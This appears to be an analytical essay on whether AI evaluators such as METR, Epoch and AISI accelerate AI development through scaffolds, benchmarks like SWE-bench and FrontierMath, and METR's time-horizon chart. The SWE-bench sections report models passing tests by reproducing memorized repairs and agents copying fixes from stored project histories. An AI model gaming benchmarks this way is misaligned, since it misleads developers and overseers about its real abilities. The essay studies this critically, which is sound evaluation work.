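Some developers could have learned about METR's methods before publication. OpenAI gave METR computing credits and technical support for the March 2024 experiments, and Anthropic collaborated on the early fine-tuning work that led to them. This doesn't show that either company adopted anything from METR. But evaluators and developers can also share methods privately, which a policy on publication doesn't cover.

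### Inspect and its users

The AI Security Institute made its Inspect software open source in May 2024. The documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, lists ready-made parts for writing prompts, giving models tools, running long conversations and grading the results. Other programmers can add new elicitation techniques as packages, so someone who finds a better way to run an agent can share it for any Inspect user to install.

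AISI reports that more than 240 people have contributed to the main code and that a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made evaluations. AISI has since published an Engineering Playbook on the systems that support the tests, including how to run untrusted code safely, control costs and operate the largest open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on a supercomputer.

The evidence about who uses Inspect mostly concerns other evaluators. Apollo Research tried it for three months and then abandoned its own framework, saying that Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR calls it absolutely central to its evaluations. AISI says that other government institutions have adopted it and that companies use it, but names no AI developer. OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists AI developers among the intended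 users, and Inspect's creator says he wanted governments, researchers and AI companies to work together on it. These statements describe intentions, so they don't show that AI developers actually use Inspect.

If a leading developer uses Inspect, it probably gains little. The best available figure is that Inspect saved Apollo some months of engineering, and Apollo had far fewer engineers than OpenAI or Google. To train agents, a large developer already needs software that runs them safely and scores them. A small company that is trying to catch up could save more. The ready-made evaluations could help in a different way, because developers can use graded tasks for training.

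### Biology and cyberattacks

Evaluators can publish test software without publishing the dangerous content they run through it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it opens its methods and infrastructure "where we can", and it has released Inspect Cyber, an open-source version of its framework for testing agents on cyberattacks. It reports results as success rates at four levels of difficulty. Models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% about two years later. Officials can use these figures to see how fast the danger is growing, and publishing them doesn't reveal how to carry out an attack.

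Evaluators have more reason for secrecy in biology, because a question about a dangerous procedure may have to describe part of it, and a transcript of a good answer would be more dangerous still. The main concern is that a malicious person could use the material. A better way to extract such answers would give a developer little it could sell. In cyber tests, dangerous skills are harder to separate from commercially useful ones. An agent that searches unfamiliar code, runs experiments and recovers from its mistakes will be better at both breaking into systems and ordinary programming. A general improvement to a cyber agent is therefore more likely to help a developer than an improvement to a biology test, even if the evaluator removes every detail of the attacks.

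### How much scaffolds and other additions help

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to compare many kinds of improvement on one scale by asking how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same gain in a benchmark score. Some of them worked at Open Philanthropy and Epoch, so the paper is also an example of the work whose effects are in dispute.

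Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of compute *C*, and an addition such as a web browser then raises its score. Let *C′* be the compute needed to reach the higher score without the addition. The *compute-equivalent gain* is

*C′* / *C*.

A gain of 5 means that the addition did as much for that score as training with five times the compute.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower limit on how much a method helped. For instance, Meta's researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a fairly small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 20 times as much compute to train GPT-3, so the tools improved results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would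 have.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (several tools) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Same |
| WebGPT (a web browser) | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Same |
| Chain of thought (written reasoning) | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| LATS (an agent scaffold) | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
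| Verification (a rater picks the best of 100 answers) | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Most of the additions studied improved performance as much as multiplying training compute by more than 5 would. But a gain on one task may not carry over to others. For example, a calculator may be equivalent to 20 times the training compute on arithmetic but not help with translation, whereas more training usually helps with almost everything. The cost of running the model also matters. A company might pay 80 times as much for one important program, but not for every chatbot question.

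Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers and regulators should leave a safety buffer and take precautions before a model reaches a dangerous level, because many people can afford to improve it after training. The techniques they list were already public, and several came from developers themselves, including OpenAI's WebGPT. A developer could still use the list to choose techniques, but the paper helps outsiders understand the gains more than it helps the people who produced them.

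METR's March 2024 experiment is better evidence about evaluators, because it compares an evaluator's work with a developer's. METR ran several agents on 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and questions that required web searches. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version that OpenAI had trained further by June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a model that chose among eight proposed actions. The success rate rose to 38%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

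METR had put in what it called "nontrivial effort", and its simplest agent did noticeably better than its versions of AutoGPT and another open-source agent with the same model. So METR was reasonably good at elicitation, but its contribution was still much smaller than OpenAI's. The experiment may have understated what elicitation can do, because METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, left many obvious techniques untried and expected substantial room for improvement. METR had also spent only a day or two trying to get the best out of the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look larger than it was.

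Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed newer data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same model in more than one scaffold and records accuracy and cost. In some cases, a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that prices for a fixed level of performance fall about tenfold a year, so the largest savings from switching scaffolds equaled roughly two years of price declines. After they accounted for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the differences in scores than the choice of model.

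The hundredfold figure is an extreme, so publishing a good scaffold will usually make less difference than that. The figure also depends on the general scaffold used for comparison, and a specialized scaffold may fit its benchmark so closely that it is no use elsewhere. On GAIA, a test of research and tool use, the same switch made some models better and others worse. A scaffold copied from an evaluator may therefore not suit the developer's model.

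METR's 2026 comparison found much less to gain from switching scaffolds. Many people had told METR that its simple scaffolds must be holding models back, given how much work companies had put into their own programming agents. METR therefore ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared their time horizons with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. To check whether the differences could be due to chance, it repeatedly drew random samples from the results and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

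METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case it had run out of tokens, but the result barely changed. The comparison covers only two models, and a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex might have done better. Claude Code and Codex are also mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, while METR's agents work alone. Still, METR had found no major improvement in several earlier tests of the companies' agents.

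The two findings are compatible. Gundlach and colleagues mostly measured how cheaply a scaffold reaches a given score, while METR gave its agents generous budgets and measured how long a task they could complete. A scaffold can save a lot of money without making a model capable of harder work. Cheaper agents are valuable to developers, so an evaluator who published a much more efficient scaffold could speed up AI development even if it didn't let models complete longer tasks.

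One critic of METR has argued that evaluators give people false confidence if they elicit poorly, and do competitive work on AI agents in public if they elicit well. Measurements so far make this dilemma less severe than it sounds, because METR's scaffolds seem good enough to keep up with commercial ones on its tasks, but ordinary enough that a leading developer would gain little from them. A rival could also find a proven design elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues note, for example, that the code of Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. They also suspect that developers will increasingly train models and scaffolds together, which would make it harder for outsiders to match the result or contribute to it.

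### ARC-AGI-3: methods from the developer

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it and is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, originally gave every model the same simple harness so that comparisons would be fair. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, and OpenAI wanted to know why a model that had done well at other games did so poorly at these.

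OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's low score to how the harness handled memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with summaries, a technique it calls *compaction*. The same model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

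In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning and used compaction. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the second harness. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra was about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens with the second. ARC Prize now plans to report both scores, because the standard harness is better for comparing models and the other better shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools.

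Publishing Astra's scores with both harnesses hasn't prevented confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people, including its own reporters, compared that with the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol had scored with the standard harness. A fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a huge improvement over 7.8%.

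In this case the method went from the developer to the evaluator. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so it learned no new technique from ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI does credit ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's failures with prompting it to look more closely, but it found a problem with the test. If ARC Prize had been testing for a dangerous ability using only its standard harness, it would have badly underestimated the model.

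Outsiders can still find large improvements, at least on puzzle games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its open-source harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, and The Next Web reports that a harness from Nvidia also got the model through every level. Neither harness came from a safety evaluator. Anthropic could study the Strands harness, since it is open source. But the 99.95% figure comes from the harness's maker, and a harness that works on these games may not help much with the work Anthropic's customers want done.

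An evaluator that borrows a developer's methods gives that developer nothing new, but it becomes more dependent on the company it is supposed to check. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that its second harness preserves. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025 under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public account because the company had shared sensitive information. Under such terms, outsiders have little way of knowing whether the developer gave the evaluator its best methods.

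## Do benchmarks become training targets?

Unlike a scaffold, which changes how people use a model, a benchmark can lead a developer to change the model itself. This can happen in four ways.

### Four ways a benchmark can help a developer

Suppose an evaluator publishes 300 calendar bugs with their tests, and the best agent fixes 30% of them.

A developer's engineers can read a model's failed attempts at a benchmark to see where it is weak. For example, they may find that it usually edits the wrong file. If they teach it to search the code properly, its score should rise, and it should also get better at other programming work.

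The published ranking also gives companies a goal to compete for. The effect on real ability depends on how they pursue it. Training an agent to test each repair before submitting it makes it better at programming, but tuning prompts to the grader's quirks does little beyond raising the score.

The benchmark's format may be more useful for training than its 300 tasks. To build the benchmark, the evaluator had to work out how to turn an old bug report into a task that a computer can grade. Anyone can apply the same procedure to thousands of other programs and train a model on the results without using the benchmark itself. If the new tasks are varied enough, the model learns skills it can use elsewhere.

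Finally, the answers can leak into training, which developers call *contamination*. The bugs are old, so the repaired code is on the internet and a model may have been trained on it. The model can then pass by reproducing the repair it memorized, which raises the score while barely improving the model. This may slow the developer down a little, because its researchers can no longer tell which of their changes work.

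All four have happened to SWE-bench, the larger benchmark that SWE-bench Verified comes from. University researchers created SWE-bench, so it is evidence of what benchmarks can do in general, but METR, Epoch and the AI Security Institute are responsible for little of its effect on AI progress.

### SWE-bench as a diagnosis and a goal

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, October 2023) started with about 90,000 *pull requests*, or proposed code changes, from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

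Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the problems. It couldn't open files or run code. A search program chose files for it to read, and it had to write the whole repair in a single response. In almost half of the cases, a search limited to about 27,000 tokens missed every file that the human programmer had edited. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it resolved 4.8%. When they also cut most of the code that the repair didn't touch, it resolved 5.9%.

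The paper showed developers what to work on by reporting that models had trouble finding the right place in a large program and did worse when given irrelevant code. A scaffold called SWE-agent soon let models search through a program, and *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2024) credits better interfaces of this kind with significant gains. But a programmer who tried to use Claude 2 on a large project would have noticed the same weakness within an afternoon, so the paper probably saved developers little time.

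OpenAI then made SWE-bench a better target. Some of the original tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and in August 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. It did this partly for safety, because its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes tracking what models can do as autonomous programmers. Developers soon reported their scores on Verified whenever they announced a leading model. The best models resolved 40% to 52% of the issues in early 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), and 80.9% by February 2026.

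Nobody has measured how much of that rise came from companies competing over the score. Customers would also pay for programming agents, so companies would have had a reason to improve them without any benchmark.

### Training sets in the same format

Jimenez and colleagues released a training set with the benchmark and called it essential for advancing open models. It had about 19,000 examples from 37 other projects. Each example contained an issue and the human-written fix but no working tests, so a model could imitate fixes but couldn't learn from its own attempts. The two small models they trained on this set resolved at most 0.70% of the benchmark when the models had to rely on the search program.

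Pan and colleagues supplied the missing tests in December 2024. They reused SWE-bench's own scripts to extract tasks from 11 projects outside the benchmark and to check that the tests worked. After about 200 hours of human labor, they had 2,438 tasks, which they named SWE-Gym. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt some of the tasks, then fine-tuned an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family on 491 successful attempts. The open model's score on Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. It reached 32.0% when a second model, also trained on SWE-Gym, chose the best of several attempts. The training tasks came from projects outside the benchmark, so the new training can't have raised the score by leaking the answers.

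Graham Neubig, whose benchmark of web-based tasks Open Philanthropy had funded, co-created SWE-Gym. SWE-Gym also used his company's scaffold, by then renamed OpenHands. Open Philanthropy's grant was for a different project, so this overlap doesn't make SWE-Gym a result of the grant. But the overlap shows how hard it is to fund academics who measure agents without also supporting people who train them.

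Other groups then made the tasks easier to produce. *R2E-Gym* (2025) used 4,578 environments, again from projects outside SWE-bench. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) explains that the R2E-Gym method needs no human-written pull requests or tests, and that another project, SWE-smith, makes new tasks by rewriting functions and combining bugs. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the approach to other programming languages and no longer has a person check each task. It describes the supply of working environments as the bottleneck in training programming agents. If so, a format that makes environments easy to produce removes an obstacle to training them.

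*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu et al., 2026), the largest of these projects, used AI agents to build 45,320 environments from about 572,000 pull requests. This cost $891,000, or roughly $20 per environment. Many were impossible or too easy. In one, the issue named the file to change and the text to replace. The group spent another $576,000 on running attempts and selecting tasks of useful difficulty, which left about 9,000 tasks that cost about $163 each in total. That is somewhat less than the usual prices that Barber and Denain heard, but the comparison is rough because commissioned tasks may be harder or more original.

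A Qwen model trained on successful attempts at these tasks scored 66.0% on Verified. The training also raised mathematics test scores by up to 12 percentage points and science test scores by up to 5. A model can't improve at mathematics by memorizing repairs to Python projects, so these gains are good evidence that training on this format can raise real ability. But they are the largest gains, and the group started from fairly old models with plenty of room to improve.

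Public training sets seem to have helped the followers more than the leaders. SWE-Gym's 32.0% came shortly before the best models reached 40% to 52%, and the 66.0% came when they were already at about 81%. The open models in SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym also learned from recordings of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at work, so they gained some of their skill from the leading companies. Fu and colleagues say industry already has training environments at scale, with unreleased infrastructure, and other firms now sell environments to developers. Public code, bug reports and tests were available to anyone, so a leading developer would probably have combined them in the same way without SWE-bench, though perhaps some months later.

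### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one independently, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the tasks:

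| Defect | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular repair | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 5.1% |

In one task, the tests are too narrow. They load a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another task, the tests are too wide because the original programmer fixed three issues at once and the description covers only one of them.

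The 59.4% applies to tasks that OpenAI chose because a good model had trouble with them. These 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the real share of flawed tasks could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Epoch AI had previously estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and called it "relatively low". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also looked for contamination because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them involved the software Django. The task's tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that the setting had probably appeared around Django 4.1, a detail that apparently came from the release notes.

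OpenAI tested other models by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had each task's description, repair and tests, and changed its approach as it went. Separate models judged how much the tested model revealed and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples it published. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original repair or exact details for some tasks. Gemini reproduced a task's description and repair from its identification number alone.

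OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI had a competitive reason to discredit it, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own model. Its claim that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement has weaker support. The experiment proves that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many or how much this raised their scores.

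Scores kept rising. Vals AI, which compares models on many benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% on *SWE-bench Verified* as of September 1, 2026, all with the same minimal scaffold. It has stopped running this benchmark on new releases because the scores leave too little room for improvement.

These results are hard to explain by programming skill alone. At 97.0%, Claude Opus 5 passed 485 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found defective. A very good programmer could pass some of those fairly, by guessing the name a project would use or by noticing and fixing related bugs. Claude Opus 5 probably passed the rest partly by remembering the solutions. Task difficulty also now has almost no effect on pass rates. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all 42 tasks that would take a person one to four hours,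 but only 95% of those that would take 15 minutes to an hour. This could be because the model finds all the tasks easy or because it remembers the solutions.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how the company then audited this benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was unsound and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable.

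Some agents could look up the answers without having memorized them. Artificial Analysis, another company that compares models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it found models copying repairs from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch prevents this in its runs of SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off internet access.

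### How much of the progress was real

METR asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much such judgments vary, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%.

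Even after this adjustment, about half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have been good enough to accept. The models' average score was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the tests did. Some patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some failed to solve the problem.

The maintainers' ratings did improve from older to newer models, so the rise in scores was partly real. The automated score seemed to rise 9.6 points a year faster than the ratings, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference depends on which models are included. METR also notes that the agents had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study can't show how much of the later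 rise to 97% was real.

Scores can also rise without any change to the model. Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits for Verified in February 2026 and found that the same models scored significantly higher.

### FrontierMath and its hidden sponsor

Epoch designed FrontierMath to avoid the leaks that spoiled SWE-bench. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, the problems were new and unpublished, and existing models solved no more than 2% of them. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or write them in shared online editors. Many of the mathematicians assumed that only Epoch would have the full set.

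Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except that it would get only the problems for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could therefore run most of the benchmark on an experimental model whenever it liked.

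Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before December 20, when OpenAI presented o3 and announced that it had scored 25.2%. The previous best was 2.0%. Epoch updated its paper that day to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

Those details came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch complained online that contributors had not been informed. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a co-founder of Mechanize, apologized. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the sponsor and that Epoch should have negotiated harder, particularly for the sake of the mathematicians. Epoch then acknowledged that, although it couldn't name OpenAI, the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors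 that an AI company was paying. Many of them had not been told about any corporate sponsor. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and access to data before they took part.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally promised not to train on the problems. He wrote as if the holdout set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that Epoch was still developing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

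Critics wanted OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems to be in writing, though outsiders could not have checked whether it kept a written one either. Their better objection was that the promise covered too little. OpenAI could still try one change after another on a small model and keep whatever raised the score, without training on the problems. A company that has to send each finished model to Epoch and wait for a score can't do this nearly as often.

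Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible because work on the problems seems to have begun around September 2024, which left little time to use them before December. His statement didn't cover later models. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wanted OpenAI to disclose whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly. Neither Marcus nor the other critics produced evidence that it had.

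Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported in December. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model was not the one it had tested, and it may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different selection of problems. But anyone who took the 25% as the released model's score would have been badly misled.

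OpenAI also paid Epoch to write harder problems, which became Tier 4 of FrontierMath. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

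It is hard to say how much of this progress FrontierMath caused. Three hundred problems are too few to matter much as training material for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians itself. One reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. Epoch gave OpenAI a trustworthy measure of progress on very hard mathematics sooner than OpenAI could have built one from nothing. McAleese described hard, uncontaminated benchmarks as incredibly valuable. The secrecy may have sped up the work further, because some mathematicians would have refused to write problems for OpenAI.

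### Safety benchmarks that reward general ability

A developer can also compete on a benchmark meant to measure safety. If stronger models automatically score better on it, a company can make its models stronger and present the result as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested how often this was possible.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the tests on a common scale and used *principal component analysis*, a method that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score was

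*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂,

where *z*₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first test and *w*₁ is the weight of that test. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

The group then compared how the models ranked on this number with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models without ties, the correlation is

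1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *D* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on ability, and 1, 2, 4 and 3 on safety. Two of them differ by one place, so *D* is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%.

Ren and colleagues found that general ability had a correlation of 78.7% with scores on MT-Bench, in which a language model rates conversations, and 62.1% with scores on Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlations with training compute were almost the same. The researchers' tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. By this standard, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measured general ability about as well as the tests designed for it.

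The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title might suggest. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure which answers people prefer, and people prefer answers from smarter models. Developers used these benchmarks to test *alignment*, meaning how well a model does what people want, but the benchmarks don't test whether a model would deceive its users or help with a cyberattack. A correlation between models can't show that work on safety makes models more capable, because companies with more computing power may do more work on both safety and capabilities. The sample also included models such as Llama 2 and Falcon, which newer models surpassed long ago.

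Dangerous-capability evaluations should give the opposite result. Ren and colleagues reversed scores where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. On that scale, a model that becomes better at hacking gets a lower score. A developer can't advertise the lower score as progress on safety, although it might advertise the hacking skill to customers as a way to help defend their systems.

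### Whether developers' private tests make public ones unnecessary

During the FrontierMath dispute, one commenter asked why it mattered that OpenAI had the benchmark's problems when it already had a vast supply of hard problems to train on. The same question applies to most benchmarks. If developers have better tests of their own, a public one shouldn't make much difference.

Leading developers have private tests. OpenAI reports results on both internal and external benchmarks with each release. After its audit of Verified, it said it would keep investing in privately written benchmarks and gave GDPval as an example. Professionals write GDPval's tasks from their own fields, and trained reviewers grade the answers. A company that can write tests like these and study how its own models fail has little need for outsiders to point out weaknesses.

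But OpenAI has also spent a good deal on tests that outsiders made or could see. For Verified, it paid for about 5,100 expert reviews, three for each of 1,699 tasks. It reported the scores for about a year and a half, then paid for more than 800 further reviews to find out what was wrong. It also hired Epoch to produce FrontierMath and, later, Tier 4. OpenAI wrote that flawed evaluations can distort research priorities. If so, accurate results can presumably help a company choose better ones. OpenAI was writing about evaluations in general, so this doesn't show how much the public ones matter.

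Private tests are a poor substitute for public benchmarks when companies want to compare their models. Customers have no reason to trust a company's self-reported score on a test nobody else can see, and rivals can't try to beat it. Comparison is probably the main thing a public benchmark adds for a leading developer. Academics and smaller companies may gain more from public benchmarks, because they can't afford to develop all their own tests.

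Even an evaluator that keeps its tasks and construction scripts private gives developers a score to compete for. This matters more for skills that developers have neglected than for ordinary programming, where customers already reward improvements. For example, OpenAI's engineers investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3, although few customers buy AI models to play such games.

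## Do published trends bring more investment into AI?

METR's best-known publication is a chart of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. That length has risen steeply since 2019, and investors cite the chart when they argue for putting more money into AI. If an evaluator's trend data can speed up AI development by attracting investment, this chart probably has the largest effect.

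### How METR builds the chart

METR first measures how long its test tasks take people. It pays specialists in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two programmers fixed the calendar bug in 20 and 45 minutes, the geometric mean would be the square root of 20 × 45, or 30 minutes. When METR has no reliable human time for a task, it uses an estimate.

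Each model then attempts every task, six times in the current procedure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a *logistic curve* to each model's results, so that the predicted chance of success falls smoothly as tasks take people longer. One way to write the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how sharply success falls off, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the predicted chance is always one half. Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and suppose that *β* is 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be 15 minutes.

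Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 60 minutes. METR's Joel Becker used the model as an example in a talk summarized by the conference organizer, AI Engineer. It completed nearly every task that takes people up to four minutes and struggled with the longest ones.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, the points lie close to a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. For two models released *m* months apart, with horizons *h*₁ and *h*₂,

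doubling time = *m* / log₂(*h*₂ / *h*₁).

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its time horizon was 320 minutes, 5.3 times as long as the earlier model's, which implies a doubling every 3.7 months. METR fits its trend line to many models, so its estimate of the doubling time depends less on any one score.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the chart on March 19. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and again estimated about seven months for the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024.

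| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

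The first four rows come from the January 2026 recalculation. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later figures for these models may differ.

### What the numbers mean

A model's time horizon measures how hard a task is, in hours of human work. Many readers take it for the length of time the model can work without help, which METR warns is wrong. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

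A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do half of all two-hour jobs. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR times people who have never seen the project before, and compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who knows the code might finish much sooner. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR applied the same approach to other skills, including self-driving and using a computer, and found similar growth but very different horizons.

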